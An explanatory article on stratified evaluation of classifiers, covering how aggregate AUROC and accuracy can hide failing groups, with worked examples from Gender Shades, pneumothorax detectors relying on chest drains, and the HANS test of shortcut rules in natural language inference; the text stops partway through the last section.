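# Stratified evaluation: finding the groups where a classifier fails behind a good average score

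## How a good average can hide a group where the classifier guesses

Stratified evaluation is a way of testing a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes, such as X-rays into diseased and healthy or emails into spam and legitimate mail. Developers fit a classifier to examples with known answers, then measure it on a held-out test set of examples that weren't used in the fitting. The usual result is an aggregate score, one number for the whole test set. The most familiar is accuracy, the percentage of cases the classifier gets right. A stratified evaluation splits the test set by some property of the cases, called the stratifying variable, and computes the score again for each part. Each part is called a group (papers also use stratum, slice or subgroup). The extra work is worthwhile because a classifier can have a high aggregate score and still do no better than guessing on one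 group.

A well-known early example comes from face analysis. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that label a photographed face as male or female. The programs came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. For a test set the two researchers collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and a dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale. Overall accuracy ran from 87.9% to 93.7%. The error rates by skin type and sex looked like this:

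| Classifier | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Darker women made up 21.3% of the faces but between 61% and 72% of the errors. Splitting the results by sex alone or by skin type alone shows part of this disparity, but only splitting by both shows its full extent. Face++, for instance, did slightly better on darker men than on lighter men, so saying that it did worse on darker skin would be misleading.

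The overall error rate also depends heavily on who is in the test set. In IJB-A, a face dataset that the US standards agency NIST released in 2015, darker-skinned women were 4.4% of the people and lighter-skinned men were 59.4%. If IBM's classifier had kept its four error rates on that mix, its overall error would have been about 5% instead of 12.1%.

The cause of the gap is less clear. Image quality was one possibility, since the European portraits tended to be sharper. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at the South African portraits alone, which were consistent in quality and included both lighter and darker faces. The pattern held there, and all of Microsoft's errors were on darker women. Buolamwini and Gebru also warned that skin colour itself might not be the cause, because it could correlate with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data. Outsiders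 could not check this because none of the companies had said what data they trained on. Even the worst error rate in the table, 34.7%, is well below the 50% expected by chance, so the classifiers were not guessing on darker women, although they did badly.

Much stronger systems show uneven errors too. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 AI models 544 questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Across all 18, 73% of the wrong answers were mistakes of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction in a picture. (An AI model classified the errors, and a second one arrived at 72%.) Because 58% of the questions included an image, the mix of questions explains part of that 73%. The scores by category are better evidence. On the original wording of the questions, the models averaged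 98% in mathematics and algorithms and 83% in vision, so their error rate in vision was about eight times as high. The test included only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so these rates are a poor guide to everyday use, and 83% is again far from guessing.

### What to split by

Sex and skin type are demographic variables, which describe who a case is about. Fairness research has mostly used variables of this kind, in a practice called disaggregated evaluation, as *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) describes it. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026), which examines predictions of death among hospital patients, is typical of studies that combine variables to form smaller groups. It combines ethnicity, gender and insurance, and limits its main results to combinations with at least 100 patients and five deaths.

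A mechanistic variable describes how the case arose. For example, a mutation can cause disease by disabling a protein or by making it overactive, and a false statement can come from a speaker who is lying or one who is mistaken. A contextual variable describes what surrounds the case, such as whether a patient had already been treated when the X-ray was taken, or whether the doctor who ordered it suspected the disease.

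We have some reason to expect larger failures with mechanistic and contextual variables. Darker and lighter faces offer much the same evidence about sex, so a classifier that has learned from one will usually do better than chance on the other. But a protein that has stopped working may leave quite different traces from one that is overactive, and a classifier that has learned only the first kind of trace can score no better than chance on the second. The same can happen when a classifier relies on evidence from context and that context is missing.

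These variables are also harder to get. Hospitals routinely record age and sex, but someone who knows the field has to think of the mechanism and then label the cases by it. Medical imaging researchers use the term hidden stratification for unlabeled groups within a single class on which the classifier performs differently. An audit by age and sex will not find them. *KAISEN* (2026), on auditing clinical risk models, notes that an audit that finds no disparity has at least three possible explanations. There may be no disparity, the auditors may have looked at the wrong features, or the group may have been too small for the test to detect anything. The printed output is the same in each case.

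### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

Most classifiers first give each case a score, which is higher the more the case looks like a positive. A positive is a member of the class the classifier is looking for, such as a patient with the disease, and every other case is a negative. Someone then picks a threshold and labels every case above it positive. Users often can't see this choice. The programs in *Gender Shades* returned finished labels, so a customer could not see how a different threshold would have changed the results for any group.

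Suppose a classifier scores five patients. Two have the disease, with scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three do not, with scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier catches one of the two sick patients and raises one false alarm. Its accuracy is three out of five, or 60%. Its sensitivity, the share of positives it catches, is 50%. Its specificity, the share of negatives it classifies correctly, is 67%. If the threshold drops to 0.3, sensitivity rises to 100% and accuracy to 80%, though the scores have not changed.

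AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUC or ROC AUC) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative. We can compute it by pairing every positive with every negative and finding the fraction of pairs in which the positive scores higher. The five patients make six pairs. The positive patient at 0.9 scores higher than all three negatives and the one at 0.4 scores higher than two, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A tied pair counts as half, a convention explained in *svylearn* (2026), on statistical learning from survey data.

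A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and guessing scores 0.5, the chance level. Accuracy has no fixed chance level. If 90% of cases are positive, a program that always answers "positive" is 90% accurate. Balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, corrects for this. The same program has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%.

AUROC is close to a standard measure in medicine. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reviews 32 performance measures and recommends AUROC as one of four essential things to report, along with a calibration plot (which compares predicted with observed risks), a measure of clinical usefulness, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for each outcome. It is therefore useful to know what happens to AUROC when a test set contains several groups.

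### The masking effect: groups that share their negatives

Suppose the positives fall into groups but the negatives do not, as when a disease has several forms and healthy people have none of them. Each group of positives is then compared with the same set of negatives.

Write P for the number of positives, N for the number of negatives, and C for the number of correctly ordered pairs (with ties counted as half). Let group g hold P_g of the positives and account for C_g of the correct pairs. Then

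AUROC = C / (P × N)

AUROC_g = C_g / (P_g × N)

Every pair contains exactly one positive, so it belongs to exactly one group, and C is just the sum of the C_g. Substituting C_g = AUROC_g × P_g × N into the first line, the N cancels and leaves

AUROC = sum over groups of (P_g / P) × AUROC_g

The aggregate AUROC is the average of the group AUROCs, weighted by each group's share of the positives.

Now suppose 80% of the positives have a common form of the disease, on which the classifier scores 0.95, and 20% have a rarer form, on which it guesses. The aggregate is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.86. With 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, the classifier gets 760,000 of 800,000 pairs correct for the common form and 100,000 of 200,000 for the rare form, or 860,000 out of a million. Many readers would call 0.86 a good result. A classifier that scored 0.86 on both forms would have the same aggregate,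 so readers can't tell the two classifiers apart from that number alone.

The smaller the guessing group, the less it lowers the aggregate. If the rest still score 0.95, a guessing group that makes up 10% of the positives leaves the aggregate at about 0.91, and one that makes up 5% leaves it at about 0.93. Since no group can score above 1, the formula caps the aggregate at 1 − s/2 when a share s of the positives is at chance. An aggregate above 0.90 therefore rules out pure guessing on a fifth of the positives. Ruling it out on a twentieth requires an aggregate above 0.975, which few classifiers reach on hard problems.

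The weights also affect what developers choose to work on. Raising accuracy on the common form from 0.95 to 0.99 lifts the aggregate by 0.032. Accuracy on the rare form would have to rise from 0.50 to 0.66 to produce the same gain. Improving the common form may well be easier, since it has four times the examples. If so, a team that watches only the aggregate can report steady progress while the rare form stays at 0.50.

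Averages over classes follow a formula of the same form. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) considers an average of per-class AUROCs weighted by each class's number of positives. It proves that adding positives to one class changes this average exactly when that class's AUROC differs from the average. The same holds for groups with shared negatives. In the example, doubling the number of patients with the rare form from 200 to 400, with the same distribution of scores, lowers the aggregate from 0.86 to 0.80. Two hospitals could test the same classifier, get 0.86 and 0.80, and conclude that it transferred poorly, when they differed only in how many patients had the rare form. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* also shows that the weighted average equals the plain one only if class size and AUROC are uncorrelated. Classifiers often do best on the forms they have seen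 most, and when those forms also dominate the test set, the weighted average is higher than the plain one.

### The opposite effect: every group at chance, and a high pooled score

The derivation assumed that the groups share the same negatives. Often each group has its own, as when the groups are defined by hospital, ward or patient age. The aggregate score can then be far higher than the score for any single group.

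Take two wards of 100 patients each. In ward A, 90 patients have the disease and 10 do not. In ward B, 10 have it and 90 do not. The classifier has learned to recognise the ward and nothing else, so it gives every patient in A a score of 1 and every patient in B a score of 0. Within either ward all patients are tied, and the AUROC is 0.50. Pooling the wards gives 100 positives and 100 negatives, hence 10,000 pairs:

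| Positive from | Negative from | Pairs | Order | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 90 × 10 = 900 | tied | 450 |
| A | B | 90 × 90 = 8,100 | right | 8,100 |
| B | A | 10 × 10 = 100 | wrong | 0 |
| B | B | 10 × 90 = 900 | tied | 450 |
| Total | | 10,000 | | 9,000 |

The pooled AUROC is 0.90, but only 1,800 of the 10,000 pairs compare two patients on the same ward. Any classifier that can tell the wards apart can easily rank nearly all the other pairs.

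Overall balanced accuracy hides the failure in the same way. With the threshold at 0.5, the classifier calls everyone in A positive and everyone in B negative, which gives a balanced accuracy of 50% on each ward but 90% on the two together. Plain accuracy is consistent, at 90% on each ward and 90% overall, but it doesn't reveal the failure either, because giving every patient the same answer is 90% accurate on wards like these.

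Whether this classifier is useful depends on the job. A hospital could use it to choose the right ward for a single specialist, but it wouldn't help a doctor on ward A identify the ten healthy patients.

Milder versions appear in published results. *Development and validation of an explainable machine learning model for mortality prediction* covers intensive-care patients with lung cancer, and its model reached an AUROC of 0.791 on 335 test patients. The AUROC was 0.766 for unventilated patients (27 deaths among 190) and 0.753 for ventilated patients (44 among 145). Both scores can be lower than the overall score because the overall AUROC also compares patients across the two groups. Of the 18,744 test pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, 9,899 pair a ventilated patient with an unventilated one, and the model must have ordered about 82% of those correctly to reach 0.791 overall.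 Ventilated patients died about twice as often, so ventilation status alone helps to order those pairs. The paper took the narrow range of its group scores as a sign of stable performance, and with so few deaths the group scores are rough. Still, a doctor comparing two ventilated patients should expect an AUROC nearer 0.75 than 0.79.

*Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* has a similar table for a much larger dataset. The model's AUROC is 0.77 over about 200,000 visits, but between 0.72 and 0.74 in each of seven groups, including patients with diabetes, those with heart failure and those aged 70 or over. The groups overlap and leave some patients out, so the model may do better on patients who are in none of them. But patients in all seven groups are also admitted more often than average. Testing only within such a group removes the easy comparisons between frail and fairly healthy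 patients, and that alone would probably lower the AUROC.

### Why AUROC cannot be rebuilt from its groups

Statisticians call a measure collapsible when its value for a whole population is an average of its values in the subgroups. *Does your cost-effectiveness model answer the question of interest?* (2026) gives an example in which a treatment lowers the probability of an event by 7.8 percentage points in one half of a population and by 36.9 in the other. The drop for the whole population is 22.4 points, the average of the two. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of the event with and without treatment, is not collapsible, because its value for the population differs from the weighted average over subgroups.

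The metrics used for classifiers divide along the same line. For each one, the test is whether some set of weights always turns the group values into the aggregate:

| Metric | Weights that rebuild the aggregate |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | each group's share of all cases |
| Sensitivity | each group's share of the positives |
| Specificity | each group's share of the negatives |
| Precision (share of positive calls that are right) | each group's share of the positive calls |
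| AUROC, groups share their negatives | each group's share of the positives |
| Balanced accuracy | none in general |
| AUROC, each group has its own negatives | none in general |

*Gender Shades* provides the numbers to check the first row. Averaging Microsoft's four error rates, weighted by each group's share of the faces, gives 6.3%, the overall rate in the table. Balanced accuracy can't be averaged across groups this way because its two halves need different weights, the groups' shares of the positives for one and their shares of the negatives for the other.

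The pooled AUROC cannot be calculated from the group AUROCs and patient counts alone. With the same patients in the two wards, changing only their scores can change the pooled AUROC while each ward's AUROC stays at 0.50. If every patient in the hospital gets the same score, the pooled AUROC is 0.50. If every patient in ward A gets 1 and every patient in ward B gets 0, it is 0.90. Swapping those scores gives 0.10.

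The last two rows differ on AUROC because AUROC is an average of sensitivities. Ties aside, it is the share of positives that score above a given negative, averaged over all the negatives. When the groups share their negatives, they also share these thresholds. At each threshold, the overall sensitivity is the average of the groups' sensitivities, weighted by their number of positives, so the overall AUROC is the same weighted average of the groups' AUROCs. When each group has its own negatives, its AUROC uses thresholds taken from its own members, and averaging the groups' AUROCs generally doesn't give the overall AUROC.

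The AUROC within each group doesn't measure how positives in one group rank against negatives in another. *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) defines a cross-group AUROC for this, the probability that a positive from group m outscores a negative from group n. The pooled AUROC is the average of these values over all combinations of m and n, weighted by each combination's share of the pairs. Two groups need four values and ten groups need a hundred, so the results soon become unreadable.

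Wang and colleagues argue that the ordinary within-group AUROC is a poor guide to fairness, and their argument is good for clinics, which tend to apply one threshold to everybody. If every patient in one group scored 0.2 lower, the order within the group would not change, and neither would its AUROC. But fewer of the group's sick members would clear the threshold, so fewer would be treated. Wang's team instead proposes one figure per group, based on all pairs of patients in which at least one belongs to the group.

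An AUROC computed over every positive-negative pair with at least one member from the group detects shifted scores, but it is bad at finding a group where the classifier guesses. In the two-ward example, 9,100 pairs include a patient from ward A, and the classifier gets credit for 8,550 of them, which gives ward A an AUROC of 0.94. By symmetry, ward B also gets 0.94, although the classifier cannot tell patients on the same ward apart. The within-group AUROC of 0.50 does reveal the guessing, so readers of a group's AUROC need to know which negatives it includes.

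## Chest X-ray models, split by treatment and by prior clinical suspicion

The best-known case of hidden stratification concerns pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air gets into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Some forms cause heart and breathing failure if untreated, according to *Chest X-ray in Emergency Radiology*. A chest X-ray can reveal the condition in time, but X-rays often wait in a long queue for a radiologist. In *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays*, Taylor, Mielke and Mongan (2018) trained networks to pick out urgent X-rays so that treatment could start sooner. The common treatment is a chest drain, a tube through the chest wall that lets the air out, and it is easy to see on an X-ray.

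In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020), Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues tested a pneumothorax detector on CXR14, a public dataset of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients at the US National Institutes of Health. A text-mining program produced the labels by searching the original radiology reports for mentions of 14 findings. The detector was a DenseNet-121, a standard image-recognition network, which John Zech had already trained to reproduce a published model, CheXNet.

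Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, looked through the network's mistakes by eye and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no chest drain. Oakden-Rayner then labelled the test set for drains, and the team scored the two groups separately. The AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, about what the developers of the original model had reported, but it was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The team put the share of pneumothoraces with a drain at 80%.

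The network's AUROC of 0.77 for untreated pneumothorax is well above chance, but the network still ranks an X-ray showing the condition below one without it 23% of the time, compared with 6% when the patient has a drain.

A pneumothorax detector is meant to find untreated cases. If a patient has a drain, a doctor has already found the pneumothorax and treated it, so an alert adds nothing. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon make the general point with an imaginary cancer detector in *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification*. Suppose doctors and the detector each catch 95% of cancers, and 5% of cancers are a fast-growing type where any delay shortens the patient's life. Doctors train hard to spot that type, so most of the cancers they miss will be other types. The detector could miss every fast-growing cancer and still catch 95% overall.

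### Do the pneumothorax figures add up?

The overall AUROC of 0.87 doesn't quite match the subgroup figures. If the two groups share the same negatives, it should be 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91, and the difference is too big to be rounding error. The sensitivities don't match either. At a specificity of 50%, the network detected 99% of the cases with a drain, 85% of those without and 94% overall, but an 80/20 mix would give 96%.

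Oakden-Rayner and colleagues do not specify which negatives they used for each group in the published paper or the 2019 preprint. They describe the groups as subclasses of the pneumothorax class, which suggests that both groups shared the ordinary negatives. In that case, the 80% is probably wrong for this test set, since both sets of figures would fit the weighting formula if about 60% of the positives had drains. If each group had its own negatives, the formula doesn't apply and the figures don't conflict with the 80%.

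The choice of negatives also affects what the 0.94 means. If the team compared pneumothoraces that had chest drains with ordinary X-rays, few of which show a drain, the network could have scored highly just by recognising drains. It could not have reached 0.94 this way if the negatives also had drains, which some patients need for other reasons, such as fluid around the lung.

Some separate evidence suggests that the network could have learned to detect chest drains from its training labels. *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (Oakden-Rayner, 2022) includes an earlier check of the CXR14 labels. Many of the X-rays with drains showed no other sign of a pneumothorax, probably because the treatment had worked. They were still labelled "pneumothorax", so a network could learn little from them except what a drain looks like. A drain is a shortcut, a feature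 that predicts the label in most of the training data but is not what makes the label true.

The same check raises a doubt about the 0.77. In a sample of 50 X-rays labelled as pneumothorax, 90% of the labels were right, but only 60% were right among the X-rays without a drain. If the other 40% really show no pneumothorax, and the network ranks them no higher than any other negative, they contribute an AUROC of 0.50. The AUROC on the genuine untreated cases, x, then follows from

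0.77 = 0.6 × x + 0.4 × 0.50

which gives x = 0.95. On those assumptions the network would be just as good on untreated cases as on treated ones, and the whole gap would come from bad labels.

That is an extreme case. If a fifth of the X-rays in the sample lacked a drain, the 60% comes from about ten images. With 20% of the labels wrong instead of 40%, x would be 0.84. Confusingly, the hidden-stratification paper also gives 90% and 60% as the share of the network's positive calls that were correct with and without a drain. The split shows that the aggregate score hid a large difference between the groups as labelled, but how badly the network does on real untreated pneumothoraces is much less certain.

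### Three ways to look for hidden groups

Oakden-Rayner found the drain problem by error auditing, in which an expert looks for patterns in a classifier's mistakes. The expert doesn't have to guess in advance which groups will fail, but does have to be able to spot the pattern in a manageable number of images. An audit can therefore easily miss a rare group, even if the classifier misclassifies nearly every image in it.

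In schema completion, experts list the kinds of case that a class contains, label the test set accordingly, and score each kind. This only finds groups that the experts thought of, and a new treatment can make the list out of date. It is also a lot of work. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon mention a skin-disease dataset with more than 2,000 diagnostic categories, far too many to test one by one. They suggest testing only groups that are both dangerous to miss and likely to be hard for a classifier. For pneumothorax detectors, these would include cases without chest drains.

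Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried schema completion on a hip-fracture detector with an AUROC of 0.994. At the threshold a hospital would use, it caught 98.1% of 643 fractures. It caught a significantly smaller share of the 38 subtle fractures (90.0%) and of the 81 "cervical" fractures, which are through the neck of the thighbone (91.1%). The AUROCs for these groups were not significantly different from the overall one, so an auditor who checked only AUROC would not have found that the detector missed about one in ten fractures in each group.

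They also used MURA, a collection of arm, hand and shoulder X-rays that radiologists had marked as normal or abnormal. A network trained on those labels had an AUROC of 0.91 overall. It scored 0.98 on metal implants, which stand out brightly on an X-ray, and 0.76 on degenerative joint disease. Joint disease had the worst score but was also the most common of the groups they examined. Its labels were poor, as the radiologists had marked only 60% of the joint disease as abnormal, compared with 92% of the fractures. The team that built MURA told Oakden-Rayner that many radiologists had taken "normal" to mean normal for the patient's age. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues doubt that the network's weakness on joint disease would harm patients, because the disease is rarely urgent or surprising.

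The third method, which they call algorithmic measurement, automates the search. Just before its final output, a network represents each image as a list of numbers. The team ran k-means clustering, which groups similar lists together, on the lists for all the test images in one class. They then looked for two clusters, each with more than 100 images, whose error rates differed sharply.

The clustering worked well for pneumothorax. Drains appeared in 84% of images in the low-error cluster and only 17% in the high-error cluster, so a person comparing the two would probably notice the tubes. It failed on MURA, where metal implants appeared in 29% of images in one cluster and 26% in the other, and joint disease was about as evenly spread. The method can only find groups that the network represents differently, and a person still has to work out what the images in a cluster have in common. It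 is an early form of slice discovery, the automatic search for failing groups.

### Four possible causes

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues propose four reasons why a classifier might fail on a group:

- The group is rare in the training data.
- Its labels are less accurate.
- Its distinguishing features are subtle.
- It lacks a shortcut that helps with the other cases.

They tested the effects of rarity and label errors directly on CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small photographs sorted into 20 broad classes, each made up of five narrower ones. They trained a network on the broad classes alone. When they removed three quarters of the dolphin pictures from the training data, accuracy fell from 78% to 64% on dolphins, but only from 69% to 65% on marine mammals as a whole. In another run, they gave a quarter of the mountain pictures wrong labels, and accuracy fell from 90% to 73% on mountains and from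 87% to 82% on the broad class that contains them.

A gap can appear without either change, though. In the unaltered dataset, every narrow class has the same number of pictures, yet the worst one could still score more than 30 percentage points below its broad class. Chance alone would produce some spread, so the team randomly shuffled the narrow labels within each broad class and measured again. The variance between groups fell by 66% on average, so most of the original spread came from real differences between the kinds of picture.

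The medical results also count against rarity as a general explanation. Metal implants were rarer than fractures in MURA and had less accurate labels, but the network detected them better. The rarest hip fracture location had only 29 cases, and the detector caught 95.7% of them, compared with 91.1% of the more common cervical fractures. Differences in how easy the features are to see probably explain much of this.

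Untreated pneumothoraces have all four problems. They are less common in the data, their labels are worse, and small ones are subtle enough that radiologists often miss them. They also lack the drain, and because there are few such cases in training, a network that relies on drains makes few training errors. Comparing 0.94 with 0.77 can't show how much each problem contributes. The paper doesn't include a more direct test of the shortcut, which would be to check whether the network gives high scores to X-rays with a drain but no pneumothorax.

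### A commercial network with no gap

In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (2021), Seah, Tang and colleagues made a similar split with a commercial product, Annalise CXR, and got a different result. The product checks a chest X-ray for 124 findings. Its developers trained it with labels for pneumothorax and also for drains, fractures and air under the skin. The test set had 2,557 examinations from Australian clinics and from MIMIC-CXR, a public American dataset. Three specialist chest radiologists labelled each examination and could consult the patient's earlier and later scans.

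For simple pneumothorax, the kind in which the heart and windpipe stay in place, the results were:

| Group | Cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All examinations | 166 | 0.981 |
| No chest drain | 65 | 0.986 |
| No air under the skin | 96 | 0.983 |
| No fractures | 130 | 0.979 |
| Patient not upright | 64 | 0.968 |

The team also tested detection of tension pneumothorax, in which the central organs of the chest shift to one side. The AUROC was 0.997 overall and at least 0.995 in every group, though there were only 49 cases.

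To score the no-drain group, Seah and colleagues removed every examination with a drain, including those of patients without a pneumothorax. Drains were a useful clue in the full test set, where 101 of the 166 positives had one but only 179 of the 2,391 negatives did. A program that detected only drains would have an AUROC of about 0.77 on the full set (the match with the earlier 0.77 is a coincidence) and exactly 0.50 on the examinations without drains. The product scored 0.986 on the examinations without drains, so it can't have been depending on drains.

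The team counted a drop in AUROC as clinically important only if it was larger than 0.05. That threshold is lenient for a product this accurate, because a fall from 0.981 to 0.931 would more than triple the number of wrongly ordered pairs. The no-drain result doesn't depend on the lenient threshold, since its difference from the overall score was +0.005 (95% confidence interval −0.002 to +0.011). For patients who were not upright, the interval was −0.030 to +0.001, so there may be a small real drop.

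The developer, Annalise.ai, paid for the study, and nine of the 11 authors worked for the company or were on secondment to it. Oakden-Rayner was one of the two who declared no interest. The product now carries the Harrison.ai name, and the company cites the work of Seah and colleagues on its website as evidence. The test X-rays came from the same population as the training data, although no patient was in both. An independent test at hospitals that had never supplied data to the developer would be more convincing.

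Seah and colleagues think the detailed training labels explain the result. Of their four stratifying variables, only body position was not among the 124 labelled findings, and it had the biggest drop. But a pneumothorax is also harder to see when the patient is lying down, as they acknowledge. They didn't train a second network on the same images without the extra labels, which would have tested the idea properly. Their test set was also labelled much more carefully than CXR14, and if bad labels caused part of the original gap, better ones would shrink it however the network was trained. The study is good evidence that a pneumothorax detector can work without relying on drains, but much weaker evidence that detailed training labels are the way to build one.

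### Splitting by what the patient's history predicts

A network could also use signs of a patient's medical history, such as old surgery or an implanted device, which can be visible on an X-ray and may be a clue to what is wrong now. The doctor already knows the history, so a network that merely infers it from the image adds little.

Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, tried to measure this with MIMIC-CXR, whose X-rays are linked to hospital records. For each X-ray, they collected only the discharge summaries from the patient's earlier hospital stays. A language model converted the summaries into lists of numbers, and a simple classifier learned to predict the X-ray's findings from these numbers. Its output is a prior probability for each finding, a rough substitute for what a doctor would suspect before seeing the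 image.

The histories were quite informative. Without the X-ray, the text classifier had an AUROC of 0.71 for pneumothorax and 0.75 for oedema, or fluid in the lungs. In a simpler version that used word counts, the most important words for pneumothorax included "tube" and "pigtail", a type of drain.

The researchers then tested an image network, again a DenseNet-121, on the quarter of X-rays with the lowest prior probability and the quarter with the highest. Its AUROC was significantly lower in the high-risk quarter for seven of the 13 findings. For oedema, it fell from 0.90 to 0.81. For pneumothorax, the AUROC was not significantly lower in the high-risk quarter (0.84) than in the low-risk quarter (0.86). It also did not differ significantly between patients with an earlier summary that mentioned pneumothorax (0.87) and those without one (0.89).

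When Wang, Zhang and Oberst set a single threshold for all patients, however, at an overall specificity of 95%, the network performed very differently in the two quarters. It detected 60% of the pneumothoraces in the high-risk quarter but only 27% in the low-risk quarter (confidence interval 12% to 43%). It gave false alarms for 11% of the high-risk patients without a pneumothorax and 3% of the low-risk ones. High-risk patients tend to get higher scores whether or not they have the condition, and AUROC within each quarter is unaffected by this shift. So a hospital that used this network to catch unexpected pneumothoraces would miss most of them.

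To find out how much the network depended on history, the team held the prior probability constant in two ways. They first used matching, pairing each positive X-ray with a negative one that had almost the same prior probability, so that history could not help tell them apart. The AUROC for pneumothorax fell from 0.88 to 0.72, and the AUROCs for all the other findings also fell significantly.

The other way was reweighting, which keeps all the X-rays but changes how much each one counts. Each patient's weight is the overall frequency of their actual result divided by the probability of that result given their history. If 4% of all X-rays show a pneumothorax, a patient who has one counts as four cases if their history gave a probability of 1%, and as a fifth of a case if it gave 20%. With these weights, history and diagnosis are no longer related. Reweighting lowered the AUROC for pneumothorax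 only to 0.86, and the drop was significant for six of the 13 findings.

A network that used only the recorded history would score about 0.50 on both tests. This one scored far higher, so most of its ability to detect pneumothorax must come from something else in the image. An older hip-fracture detector did much worse on a comparable test. Wang, Zhang and Oberst cite a 2019 study by Badgeley and colleagues, who found that the detector was no better than chance after they controlled for factors such as the type of scanner.

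The drop to 0.72 under matching is harder to interpret. Matching keeps nearly all the positives but discards most of the negatives, leaving those from patients whose histories resemble those of people with the disease. The network may do worse on these negatives because it had been using visible traces of patients' histories as a shortcut, or because the X-rays are harder to classify, for example when earlier illness has left the lungs looking abnormal. The much smaller drop under reweighting, which keeps the easy negatives in the test, suggests that difficulty explains much of the drop under matching. The researchers say they can't separate the two explanations.

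The data also leave out patients with no earlier hospital stay, who may well include many of the people with an unexpected first pneumothorax. Matching on history does not control for what has happened since the patient arrived. A drain inserted yesterday is visible on today's X-ray but missing from last year's discharge summary, so a network could pass both tests and still rely on drains.

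## Two controlled experiments on scarce training examples: sentence pairs and bird photographs

The chest X-ray studies could not separate the possible causes of a gap. Two experiments from 2019 had much more control, because the researchers named a shortcut in advance, knew how many training examples contradicted it, and could change the training and run it again. Their networks are small and old by today's standards, so the scores are out of date. But the experiments supported what is still the usual explanation for failures of this kind, called under-coverage, which means that the training data has too few examples of a group for a model to learn what identifies the right answer for that group.

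### Sentence pairs that break a rule of thumb

In natural language inference, a program is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. It labels the pair "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" otherwise. A standard training set was MNLI, which has 392,702 crowdsourced pairs.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that networks trained on MNLI relied on three rules of thumb. They counted the training pairs for and against each one:

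| Rule | A premise implies... | A pair where the rule fails | Pairs for | Pairs against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence built from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | any complete phrase in its grammatical structure | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

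Each rule is a special case of the one above it, so the counts overlap. The overlap rule is right for 89% of the MNLI pairs it applies to. Of the 261 exceptions, 133 have a negation only in the premise, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A network can get those right with another shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever it finds that pattern, so the exceptions are weaker evidence against the overlap rule than they look. The other 128 are about one in 3,000 of the training pairs.

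To find out what the networks had learned, the team built a test set called HANS, with 1,000 sentence pairs from each of 30 templates. For every rule, five templates produce pairs where the rule gives the right answer and five produce pairs where it gives the wrong one, so the test set is stratified by whether the rule works. HANS merges "contradiction" and "neutral" into "non-entailment", so random guessing would score 50%.

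The team tested four networks. DA ignores word order, ESIM reads the words in sequence, SPINN uses a diagram of the sentence's grammar, and BERT had already trained on a huge amount of ordinary text. Averaging over the three rules gives these accuracies:

| Network | MNLI test set | HANS, rule right | HANS, rule wrong | HANS, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 99% | 2% | 50% |
| ESIM | 77% | 99% | 1% | 50% |
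| SPINN | 67% | 95% | 6% | 51% |
| BERT | 84% | 97% | 12% | 55% |

The networks in the last column labeled almost every pair "entailment". Their results look like guessing, but guessing would get about half the pairs right on each side of the split.

A network with no useful evidence about a group gets about half of its two-way choices right by chance. To do much worse, it has to be using evidence that points to the wrong answer, and if it follows such evidence every time, it scores 0%. A score of 2% is therefore a sign that the network has learned a rule that fails on this group.

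A network could also score below 50% on the non-entailment pairs by always answering "entailment". It would get 0%, because every pair in the group has the same right answer. Accuracy on MNLI rules this out, since its three answers are equally common and a constant answer would score about 33%.

Three linguists averaged 97% accuracy on the pairs. Crowdworkers scored only 76%, but their accuracy was about the same whether the right answer was "entailment" (75%) or "non-entailment" (77%), so they were probably not using the three rules.

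### Adding the missing sentence pairs

McCoy and colleagues then retrained each network on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates, which made the training set about 8% larger. BERT scored 100% on all six parts of HANS, ESIM at least 99% and SPINN at least 90%. BERT's accuracy on MNLI hardly changed, going from 84.1% to 84.4%.

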